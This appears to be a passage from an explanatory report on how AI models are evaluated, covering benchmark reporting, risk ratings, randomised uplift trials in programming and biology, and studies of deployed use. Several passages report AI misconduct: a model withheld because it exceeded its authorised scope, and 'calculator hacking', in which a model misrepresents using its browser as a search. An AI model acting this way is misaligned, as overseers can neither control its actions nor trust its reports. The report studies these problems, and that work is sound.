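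A benchmark's absence from a launch document is, on its own, weak evidence that the developer is hiding a poor result, because there are good reasons to leave one out. MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, were standard in launch documents around 2024, but models now score too high on them for the results to separate one model from another. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after its engineers found faulty tasks in it. Outsiders cannot distinguish such decisions from attempts to hide a poor result.

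For full reporting, a developer would have to list every benchmark it ran on the model, explain why it left any out, and state how many variants and prompts it tried. It would also have to test rival models with the same settings or clearly note any differences. Leech and colleagues recommend that evaluators register their analyses in advance and keep complete logs. They also doubt that disclosure alone is enough, since readers can't make sense of hundreds of pages of supplementary material and developers rarely reveal their training data. Announcing a fixed list of benchmarks before testing and reporting all of them would take a developer less work, and would let readers see whether 10 reported wins came from 10 benchmarks or 20.

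### Risk ratings and withheld models

Developers also decide what outsiders learn about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, which calls for safeguards at the levels "High" and "Critical". In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treats the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. This was the first OpenAI launch treated this way.

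A precautionary rating is partly a measurement and partly a decision about how to act under uncertainty, so a less precise test can lead to a higher rating. In a hypothetical example, a developer rates a model High unless it can rule out a success rate of 50% or more on simulated attacks. A model that succeeds in 40% of the attacks, with a margin of error of 5 points, would not be rated High. If the developer had tested the same model on fewer attacks and the margin were 15 points, the model would be rated High.

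The precaution makes sense as safety policy, and outsiders can learn from the published rating that OpenAI couldn't dismiss the risk. But researchers shouldn't treat such labels as scores. A yearly rise in the number of models rated High could mean that models have become more capable, developers more cautious, or tests less able to rule out danger.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, gives GPT-6 Astra the company's first Critical rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Most outsiders can therefore test only a version with safeguards, and a low success rate on cyberattacks might only reflect refusals. The Arena leaderboard lists only models that are generally available to the public, so its scores for Astra don't apply to the restricted version.

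In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. As a result, Arena's changelog had no entry for the model as of 26 October 2026, although Arena had added GPT-6.1 Sol to several leaderboards by then. If OpenAI had tested Astra anonymously on Arena, Arena's rules would have kept the result private.

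The report about GPT-6.1 Astra revealed that a leading model had exceeded its authority, but it included no failure rate or description of the tests that outsiders could use to compare it with other models. Because OpenAI did not release the model, a chart of the best public scores will understate what the company can build. A survey of released models will also omit this known case and so understate how often new models exceed their authority.

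### Which effects of decisions on scores are documented

Some claims that decisions influence scores rest on published rules or acknowledged actions. Others rest on motive and opportunity.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can test many variants on Arena and publish only one | Arena's rules | Documented |
| Meta chose its Llama 4 entry because it had the best Arena score | 27 private models before the launch, and an entry customised for preference | Plausible |
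| A higher Arena score brought a model more votes and data | The September 2025 rules | Documented |
| Developers raised their Arena scores by training on that data | An experiment with a small model on a related test | Plausible |
| Developers drop benchmarks on which their model does badly | Incentives, and examples of favourable comparisons | Plausible |
| A danger rating led a developer to restrict the version outsiders can test | OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra | Documented |
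| A bad test result kept a model out of the public record | Press reports about GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported, without published test data |
| Developers try less hard to elicit dangerous capabilities when a high score would delay a launch | Incentives only | Plausible |

The documented claims establish that an influence exists, but seldom how large it is. Most of the evidence missing for the plausible claims is private. Meta and Arena could settle the question about Llama 4 by publishing the scores of all 27 variants, which would show whether the published variant scored highest and by how much.

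## Randomised trials with human users

Many decisions depend on what people can do with AI models, but leaderboards and release records describe only the models themselves. A software firm wants to know how much time its programmers would save, and a regulator may want to know whether a chatbot would help a novice make a virus. Both are asking about uplift, the change in people's results caused by access to an AI system. Researchers can measure uplift with a randomised trial, in which they choose at random who gets the AI.

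### What random assignment removes and what it leaves

Suppose programmers who use AI finish their work 30% sooner than those who don't. The AI may have saved them time, or fast programmers may be more eager to try new tools. If a coin toss decides who may use AI, a programmer's speed can't influence access. In the formula for omitted-variable bias, the link δ between access and any omitted variable is then zero on average, so the variable causes no bias however strongly it affects the outcome, even if nobody has thought of it.

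In a small trial, random assignment may still give one group harder tasks by chance. It also does not affect who volunteers or which tasks they bring. If heavy AI users stay away, the estimate can be right for the volunteers but wrong for the profession, which is a failure of external validity. Dropout after assignment can do more damage. If the weakest participants without AI give up, the rest of their group will be stronger on average than the group with AI, which makes the comparison unfair and threatens internal validity.

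Participants also know whether they have AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, warns that people without it may become discouraged, or may work harder to show that they can manage without it. The trial's estimate of the AI's effect will include either reaction.

The models also change quickly. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who had worked on such trials, describes emerging solutions such as shared task libraries and test systems that record the model version. These make it easier to repeat a trial with a newer model, but each repeat still needs funding.

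### Programmers who were slower than they thought

Early trials mostly found that AI speeds up programming. Some used artificial tasks, such as building a very basic web server, and others counted output such as lines of code, which AI can increase by writing wordier programs. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) measured how long real work took. Its 16 participants were programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

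Each developer listed tasks that the project needed and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then allowed or banned AI for that task. The developer did the work, usually recorded their screen, and reported the time it took. Since the list came first, AI couldn't change which tasks counted. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues estimated

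S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI banned) − 1

from 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. S was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so AI made the developers slower. The raw averages gave +34%. By the developers' own forecasts, however, the coin had put slightly harder tasks on the AI side, and the main analysis adjusted for this.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut it by 20%, an error of about 40 percentage points on work they had just done. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. The developers misjudged the effect of the AI even though their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

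A developer who believes an optional tool is helping will keep using it, which helps explain how the AI could slow developers down. Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five: overoptimism, the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. The study randomised only whether developers could use AI, so the evidence for these explanations is observational and much weaker than the evidence for the slowdown.

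The 19% slowdown is the effect of allowing developers to use AI. In the recordings that the researchers labelled, developers did not use AI on 16.4% of the tasks where they were allowed to. If permission had no effect on those tasks, the slowdown on the others was about 19/0.836, or 23%.

METR paid participants $150 an hour both with and without AI. Some readers objected that this gave them no reason to hurry, but it would bias the comparison only if it slowed the AI tasks more. The choice of tasks is a better reason for caution. Developers had to split long jobs into pieces of two hours or less, and one participant later wrote that he had kept back some important or daunting tasks because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Becker and colleagues don't claim that their developers and projects represent most software work, and they say their results are consistent with AI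 greatly speeding up small new projects or work on unfamiliar code.

### When developers won't work without AI

In August 2025, METR followed its first trial with a second one that used newer AI tools. The second trial had 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
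| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero. The change from +19% to −18% may not be due to AI progress alone, because the first figure covers all 16 developers and the second only the 10 who came back, and pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

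Developers had come to depend on AI, and more of them refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without it. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial was therefore missing the people and tasks for which developers expected AI to save the most time. The lower pay probably kept more developers away.

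| Problem | When it arises | Likely effect on the estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Developers refuse to take part | Before the coin toss | Too low for developers in general |
| Developers withhold tasks | Before the coin toss | Too low for their work as a whole |
| Lower pay | Before the coin toss | Adds to both problems above |
| Developers don't finish tasks without AI | After the coin toss | Too low if the abandoned tasks were the slow ones |
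| Developers run several AI agents at once | While recording time | Could be too low or too high |

When problems arise before randomisation, the comparison of the remaining tasks is still fair. However, the 4% estimate could be exactly right for the tasks new developers submitted but a poor guide to the rest of their work.

Unfinished tasks distort the comparison between working with and without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. In a hypothetical example, eight tasks take 1 hour each without AI and two take 6 hours each, and AI halves every time. The average is then 2 hours without AI and 1 hour with it. If developers abandon the two long tasks when they can't use AI, the average without AI falls to 1 hour and AI appears to save no time. Adjusting for forecast task length, as in the first trial, would solve this if the forecasts were accurate.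 It wouldn't help with tasks that developers abandoned because they turned out harder than expected.

It is hard to say how long a task took when a developer does other work while an agent runs. A developer might spend 10 minutes instructing an agent, work on something else for 50 minutes, and then spend 10 minutes checking the result. Reporting 70 minutes makes the AI seem slower than it was, while reporting 20 makes it seem faster if waiting for the agent kept interrupting the developer's other work.

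### How much the missing tasks could matter

A simple correction shows how withheld tasks can change the result. Suppose AI saves 4% on the tasks that developers submit, they withhold a fifth of their tasks, and AI would save 50% on those. If all tasks take equally long without AI, the overall saving is

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50% = 13.2%

or about three times the measured figure. If each withheld task is also twice as long as a submitted one, withheld tasks make up a third of the working time and the saving rises to about 19%.

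The 50% figure is the weak point, because developers withheld tasks on which they expected AI to save a lot of time, and the first trial showed how wrong such expectations can be. An outside reanalysis of the second trial's public data estimated an overall saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the others. So AI seems to have helped more where developers expected large savings, but the difference was modest. If AI would save 12% rather than 50% on the withheld fifth of tasks, the correction raises the estimated saving from 4% to 5.6%.

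The reanalysis also found that savings varied between developers, with an estimated 25% for the one AI helped most. If half of all tasks and developers were missing, and they resembled the most favourable cases in the data, the overall saving would be about 20%. The analyst chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large difference, and gave no margins of error. More fundamentally, the submitted tasks cannot show how AI would perform on tasks unlike any of them, such as the 20-hour job that the developer kept back.

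METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound on the true saving. This is plausible because most of the problems it found would lead it to underestimate the saving, but the true saving could still be smaller than the estimate. Developers also reported that the quality of their work sometimes differed with and without AI. If they wrote fewer tests or less documentation with AI, part of the time saved came from doing less work.

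### Other ways to measure the effect

METR is considering six other approaches. Each avoids some of these problems and has drawbacks of its own:

| Approach | What it would improve | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | More people follow the rules | Costs more, and covers only a short period of work |
| Give everyone the same fixed tasks | Nobody can withhold a task | The tasks may not resemble the developers' own work |
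| Randomise developers instead of tasks | Less selection of tasks | Even fewer people agree to take part, and the estimate is less precise |
| Records of ordinary AI use | Large amounts of data on real work | No random assignment |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and can cover many kinds of work | People misjudge their own speed |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | No need for people to give up AI | Measures the agent, not the person using it |

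Another option is to let everyone in the trial use AI. *Cyborg evals*, an online post, proposes comparing people who use current models with people who use the next generation. Recruitment should be much easier, but the trial would measure only the gain from one generation to the next. Researchers could estimate the total gain by multiplying the results of successive trials. For example, if three generations each cut the time by 10%, together they would cut it by about 27%. This assumes that each gain still applies to the work people are doing by the time of the next trial.

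Old records of people working without AI could provide the missing comparison. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on LessWrong, suggests using METR's time-horizon tasks, which already have human completion times. But it points out that these tasks are getting out of date and that AI can now do them alone, so they are of little use for measuring what a person adds.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Their estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Both answers could be accurate, because AI can greatly speed up tasks of little value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate display of their data in an hour instead of three days, but they would never have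 bothered to build it by hand.

Working three times as fast means taking 67% less time, far more than either group in the second trial saved. The survey covered later tools and different people, so overconfidence may not explain the whole gap. But respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was running its first trial, which found that AI slowed experienced developers down. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of 10 times or more. METR could examine published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

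The sample was also selective. Only about 2% of recipients replied to METR's emails, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have learned caution from the first trial or given it too much weight.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For biological risks, the important users are people who lack the skills to do harm on their own. Language models outperform experts on several tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory.

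The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory. They had to work out for themselves which materials and methods to use. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

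The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a modified virus that laboratories commonly use. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

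That interval is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of its level without AI, or more than doubling it. The trial was too small because Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

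To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. Their model assumes that the effects of AI on the different tasks are related, so each result helps to estimate the others. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate with AI was 1.4 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

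Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). But that comparison excludes people after random assignment. Although the groups lost similar numbers (13 and 12), the people lost from each may have differed, so the result for all participants is safer to rely on.

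### Why novices gained so much more on written tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) also compared novices with and without language models, but on problems they could solve at a computer. Novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison.

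Accuracy on problems and success in a laboratory are different measures, so the two ratios could differ even if the AI helped equally in both settings. But the gap is large enough to need an explanation, and there are at least four possible ones.

The laboratory trial's low power explains why it found no significant effect on the main outcome. It doesn't fully explain why the result differs from that of the written tasks, because the upper limit of 2.62 is well below 4.16. The trial would probably have detected a fourfold increase in success from using AI.

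A lack of skill at using AI probably reduced the benefit. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. On the written tasks, models working alone often beat the novices they were assisting, so those novices weren't getting the best out of the models either, but they still gained a great deal. Poor prompting alone is therefore unlikely to explain the laboratory result, though it could do more harm in a laboratory, where a beginner has to spot a wrong instruction before it ruins several days' work. Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, but this is weak evidence about skill, since struggling participants may have asked for more help.

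Physical work is harder to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. But this doesn't fully explain the pattern across tasks. AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends on careful handling and judging cells by eye, and less with assembling DNA, where the models often got the sequences and materials wrong at the planning stage. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors that the written tests didn't capture, or that matter more when every step has to be right.

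The age of the models can't explain much of the difference between the two studies, because both used models from around mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But the models' age matters a lot when applying the results today. The treatment changed even during the laboratory trial, since participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. The trial provides little evidence about newer models that make fewer errors with DNA sequences.

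The evidence from earlier trials is limited. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies of whether AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two earlier laboratory studies had 8 and 10 participants. A trial with 15 teams found no significant uplift, and one with 50 experts and 50 students found at most mild uplift. In another controlled trial, people did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4. Results can therefore differ considerably between two models from the same developer, which is a reason to be careful with any general claim about "AI uplift".

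Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. A real attempt would be harder in that participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But a determined person might be more skilled with AI than a student after four hours of training, or have better software around the model. Most experts interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such evaluations, thought that participants in tests of maximum capability should have training or experience with AI. The standard adds that these tests may also need models without safeguards. The laboratory trial met this condition at least in part by switching off the safety classifiers.

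### Principles for future trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out five principles. Four are Shadish, Cook and Campbell's types of validity, and the fifth is that outsiders should be able to see, check and repeat the work. The framework turns these into 33 guidelines, several of which address problems in the trials above:

- measure participants' skill and experience with AI before assigning them to groups;
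- fix the model version, or at least record any change;
- track who actually uses AI, including people who aren't supposed to;
- make the main comparison between the groups as assigned, whether or not people used the AI they were given;
- choose one main outcome in advance, and publish the plan, data and code.

It also suggests a standard form for conclusions, covering the people and tasks, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its interval, the comparison and the period. The biology result would then read: "Among novices in the Boston area, the success rate on three laboratory tasks over eight weeks was 5.2% with access to mid-2025 language models, compared with 6.6% with internet access alone (ratio 0.79, interval 0.24 to 2.62)." A headline such as "AI doesn't help people make viruses" would not meet this standard, because it omits the model, the comparison and the margin of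 error.

The strictest guideline is to require a p-value below 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. METR's first trial would not meet this threshold, because its interval of +2% to +39% implies a p-value of about 0.03. Under the guidelines, such a result would be called "suggestive" rather than dismissed. The guidelines also recommend planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 at the stricter threshold, a trial needs about 300 people in each group, compared with 175 at the usual one. A sample that large is feasible for an online study but hardly feasible for an eight-week laboratory study.

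After a pilot of a laboratory protocol with volunteers, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, and that a rich description of how AI changes people's work is more useful. Close observation can reveal things that a success rate can't, such as the models' mistakes with DNA sequences, but a regulator can't learn from it whether AI raises the success rate by a tenth or triples it.

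A strict threshold also reduces only one kind of error, false claims of an effect. That suits a firm deciding whether to buy an AI tool, but in a trial of dangerous capabilities, missing a real effect may be worse, and a stricter threshold makes that more likely. The guidelines mention a better method for such cases, equivalence testing, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and then check whether the data rule out an effect that large. The biology trial's upper limit of 2.62 would offer some reassurance about mid-2025 models if a regulator could tolerate anything less than a tripling of novices' success, but it would leave the question open if the regulator's limit were a doubling.

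The framework's developers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes trials better.

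## Observation of deployed systems

In METR's second trial, developers refused to work without AI or held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. Records of ordinary use avoid this problem because nobody has to work without AI. They also cover work that involves real colleagues, old code and customers, so they are the most direct check on whether a test score holds outside the test. But people choose when to start using AI, other things change over the same period, and the logs contain only what somebody decided to record.

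### A firm that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling its engineers' productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging adds them to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

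That figure includes the effect of everything else that changed at the firm. Comparing AI users with non-users would also be biased, because early adopters submitted far more pull requests even before they had the tools. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output after starting to use AI with the same developer's earlier output, relative to coworkers in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level.

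Economists call this design difference-in-differences. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI, adopters' output would have changed in the same proportion as their colleagues'. If the target led everyone to split their work into 10% more pull requests, the comparison would cancel that out. But it would not correct for the keenest developers starting to split their work, or to work longer, in the same month they adopted AI. Adopters' output was flat before they started using AI, which is reassuring but can't rule out a change that began at adoption. When He and colleagues looked for signs of such a change, they found that the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting would have made it smaller, and that extra working days explained at most about a fifth of the gain.

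The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. On a logarithmic scale, 1.46 is a gain of 0.38. Only 0.11 of that gain (an increase of about 12%) comes from starting to use AI. The other 0.27 comes from developers submitting more as they accumulate AI-written code. He and colleagues treat this pattern as an association, since productive developers also accumulate such code faster. About 70% of the preferred estimate could therefore reflect reverse causation. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods may underestimate the effect, because they attribute the firm's steep rise in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI adoption.

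He and colleagues call their results an upper bound for the industry because conditions at the firm were favourable. The firm did not cap AI spending, and its monthly spending on Claude Code alone rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. It also had a lot of new code. Adoption raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This may partly explain why the results differ from those of METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down on large, mature projects. The upper bound is a judgement about how this firm compares with others, and a firm with later models could still exceed it.

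The outcome also changed meaning during the study. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the firm moved much of its reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. A merged pull request in 2026 had therefore often passed a different check from one in early 2025. The share that developers later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems.

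### From code written to software used

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It tracked each developer's work through several stages, from lines of code to releases, the numbered versions that people can install.

| Outcome | Increase with autocomplete | Increase with agents that work alongside the developer | Combined increase, all tools |
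|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | About 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | About 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | About 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | About 30% |

Counting lines of code would lead to the conclusion that AI had transformed programming, while counting releases would show a useful but modest gain, even though both counts were correct.

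Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. They avoided non-adopters from the same year because those developers might have been using AI privately or been less active for other reasons. They assumed that without the tool, the adopter's activity would have changed as the matched developer's did a year before, so any other difference between the two years counts as an effect of AI. He and colleagues' comparison within each month removes such differences, but it may still include coworkers who use AI without leaving a trace in the logs.

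People may also adopt a tool because they are about to start a busy period. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Commits settled about 23% higher after people adopted Docker, compared with 109% after they adopted the AI agents, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the rise among agent adopters.

Comparing 180% with 30% somewhat overstates the gap between commits and releases. The 180% rise in commits includes those by autonomous agents, while the 30% rise in releases excludes these agents because they cannot make releases. Without them, commits rise by about 145%. The release figures also cover only developers who had made a release shortly before adopting a tool, which for Claude Code means 2,800 of 17,346 users. Even so, for both autocomplete and the agents that work alongside developers, releases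 increase far less than lines of code or commits.

All these figures are averages of individual percentages. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. Agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter, so total output grew by less than the averages suggest.

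Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing. If output at one stage is multiplied by A and human effort stays fixed, output at the next stage is multiplied by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly a stage depends on the one before it, and σ is how easily more code can replace human effort. The autocomplete results are best fit by θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which gives ρ = −3. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, and the model predicts a gain of about 9% in releases five stages later, close to the 10% observed. This match is weak support for the model because the researchers chose θ and σ to fit these results. With the same values, the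 model predicts much smaller gains in files, commits and pull requests than the agents achieved. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help directly at the later stages, though the model could instead be wrong.

The researchers then looked at app stores. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps had risen sharply in Apple's store and in Google's store for browser extensions, and more mildly in the Android store, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen. MIT Sloan's summary of the work also reports no matching increase in downloads or user reviews. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find good ones, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The store figures also have no comparison group and leave out software that firms write for their own use.

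*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of the Python functions that US programmers publish on GitHub. According to the summary on the study's data page, this has raised quarterly output by 3.6%. This figure doesn't contradict the larger ones above, because it measures a different outcome, code contributions, across programmers in general, many of whom use little or no AI.

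### Better models or more practice

At the firm that He and colleagues studied, developers produced 1.51 times their earlier output after three months with AI and 1.99 times after nine. Developers may have become better at using AI, or the models may have improved. The difference matters to a firm about to adopt AI, because it can buy a better model immediately, but its developers would need months of practice.

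Demirer and colleagues favour better models as the explanation for a rise in Claude Code's effect on its users' commits. Among people who took up the tool within three weeks of its launch, the effect declined and levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, then rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, saw no such rise.

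He and his colleagues doubt that such records can isolate the effect of a model. They added a false release date in August 2025, when no new model came out, and it seemed to raise output as much as the real releases did. AI use was rising steeply across the firm, so almost any date in that period would have looked like a turning point. The Claude Code chart is open to a similar objection. Because everyone started within the same three weeks, the effect of practice is hard to separate from other changes over the same months. Gradual learning doesn't easily explain the sudden rise after Opus 4.5, but a firm could get much better evidence by giving a new model to a random half of its developers a month before the rest.

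### Whether scores drive adoption

Models with high benchmark scores may have more users because buyers read the scores, or because good models both score well and please the people who try them. Developers with many users may also learn from those users how to improve their next model. A correlation between scores and user numbers fits all three explanations.

Adoption dates give a little more information. In Demirer and colleagues' data, adoption of Claude Code climbed steeply around the release of Opus 4 in May 2025. Adoption of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, jumped in early June 2025 when OpenAI gave it internet access, then stayed roughly level through the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A benchmark of the model alone would not measure the effect of internet access, which is a feature of the product. Even the rise in Claude Code adoption doesn't show that benchmark scores attracted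 users, because a release changes scores, quality and publicity on the same day.

Studying moments when a score changed but the model didn't would be more informative. For example, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, and evaluators sometimes correct answer keys. If adoption shifted after such an event, users would be responding to the scores themselves. To test whether adoption also affects scores, researchers could compare developers that train on their users' conversations with developers that don't. Usage inside companies is weak evidence either way, since employees often use whatever their employer has bought.

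### Tests built from real conversations

A developer can also build a safety test from records of use, which makes the sampling frame much closer to the target population. OpenAI researchers wrote about such "production evaluations" in December 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, later measured how well the method forecasts a model's behaviour:

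1. They took a random sample of conversations with OpenAI's current model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. Another language model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind became the forecast.
4. After the new model's release, they applied the same checks to its real conversations.

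Williams and colleagues compared these forecasts with one of OpenAI's standard safety tests, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. This is a rare direct comparison of test scores with behaviour in use. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulated conversations correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the standard test predicted 7. On extremist content, the standard test gave both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 a failure rate of 0%, although the rate in real use rose more than fivefold.

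The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that roughly separated the common kinds from the rare ones would correlate strongly. A forecast that rates will not change is harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, and no more accurate overall. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9, but nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

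The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate had been 11, so the forecast was also wrong about the direction of change. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to the harness, because their test software differed from the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

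The team revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before any member had looked at the outcomes, so the results are a fair test of the method, but not of what OpenAI could have predicted on release day. The method greatly reduced the cues behind evaluation awareness. A detector classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of runs from conventional tests.

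### What privacy and rare events leave out

OpenAI says in its summary of the work that it analysed about 1.3 million conversations, all from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. These exclusions are mostly reasonable, but they introduce selection bias. People with something to hide seem more likely to use temporary chats, so the sample may understate misuse. It also contains little evidence about how a model treats a company's confidential files.

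Privacy also prevents outsiders from repeating the test on the same data. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 published with participants' consent. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could learn something from such forecasts, but not enough to check a developer's figures closely.

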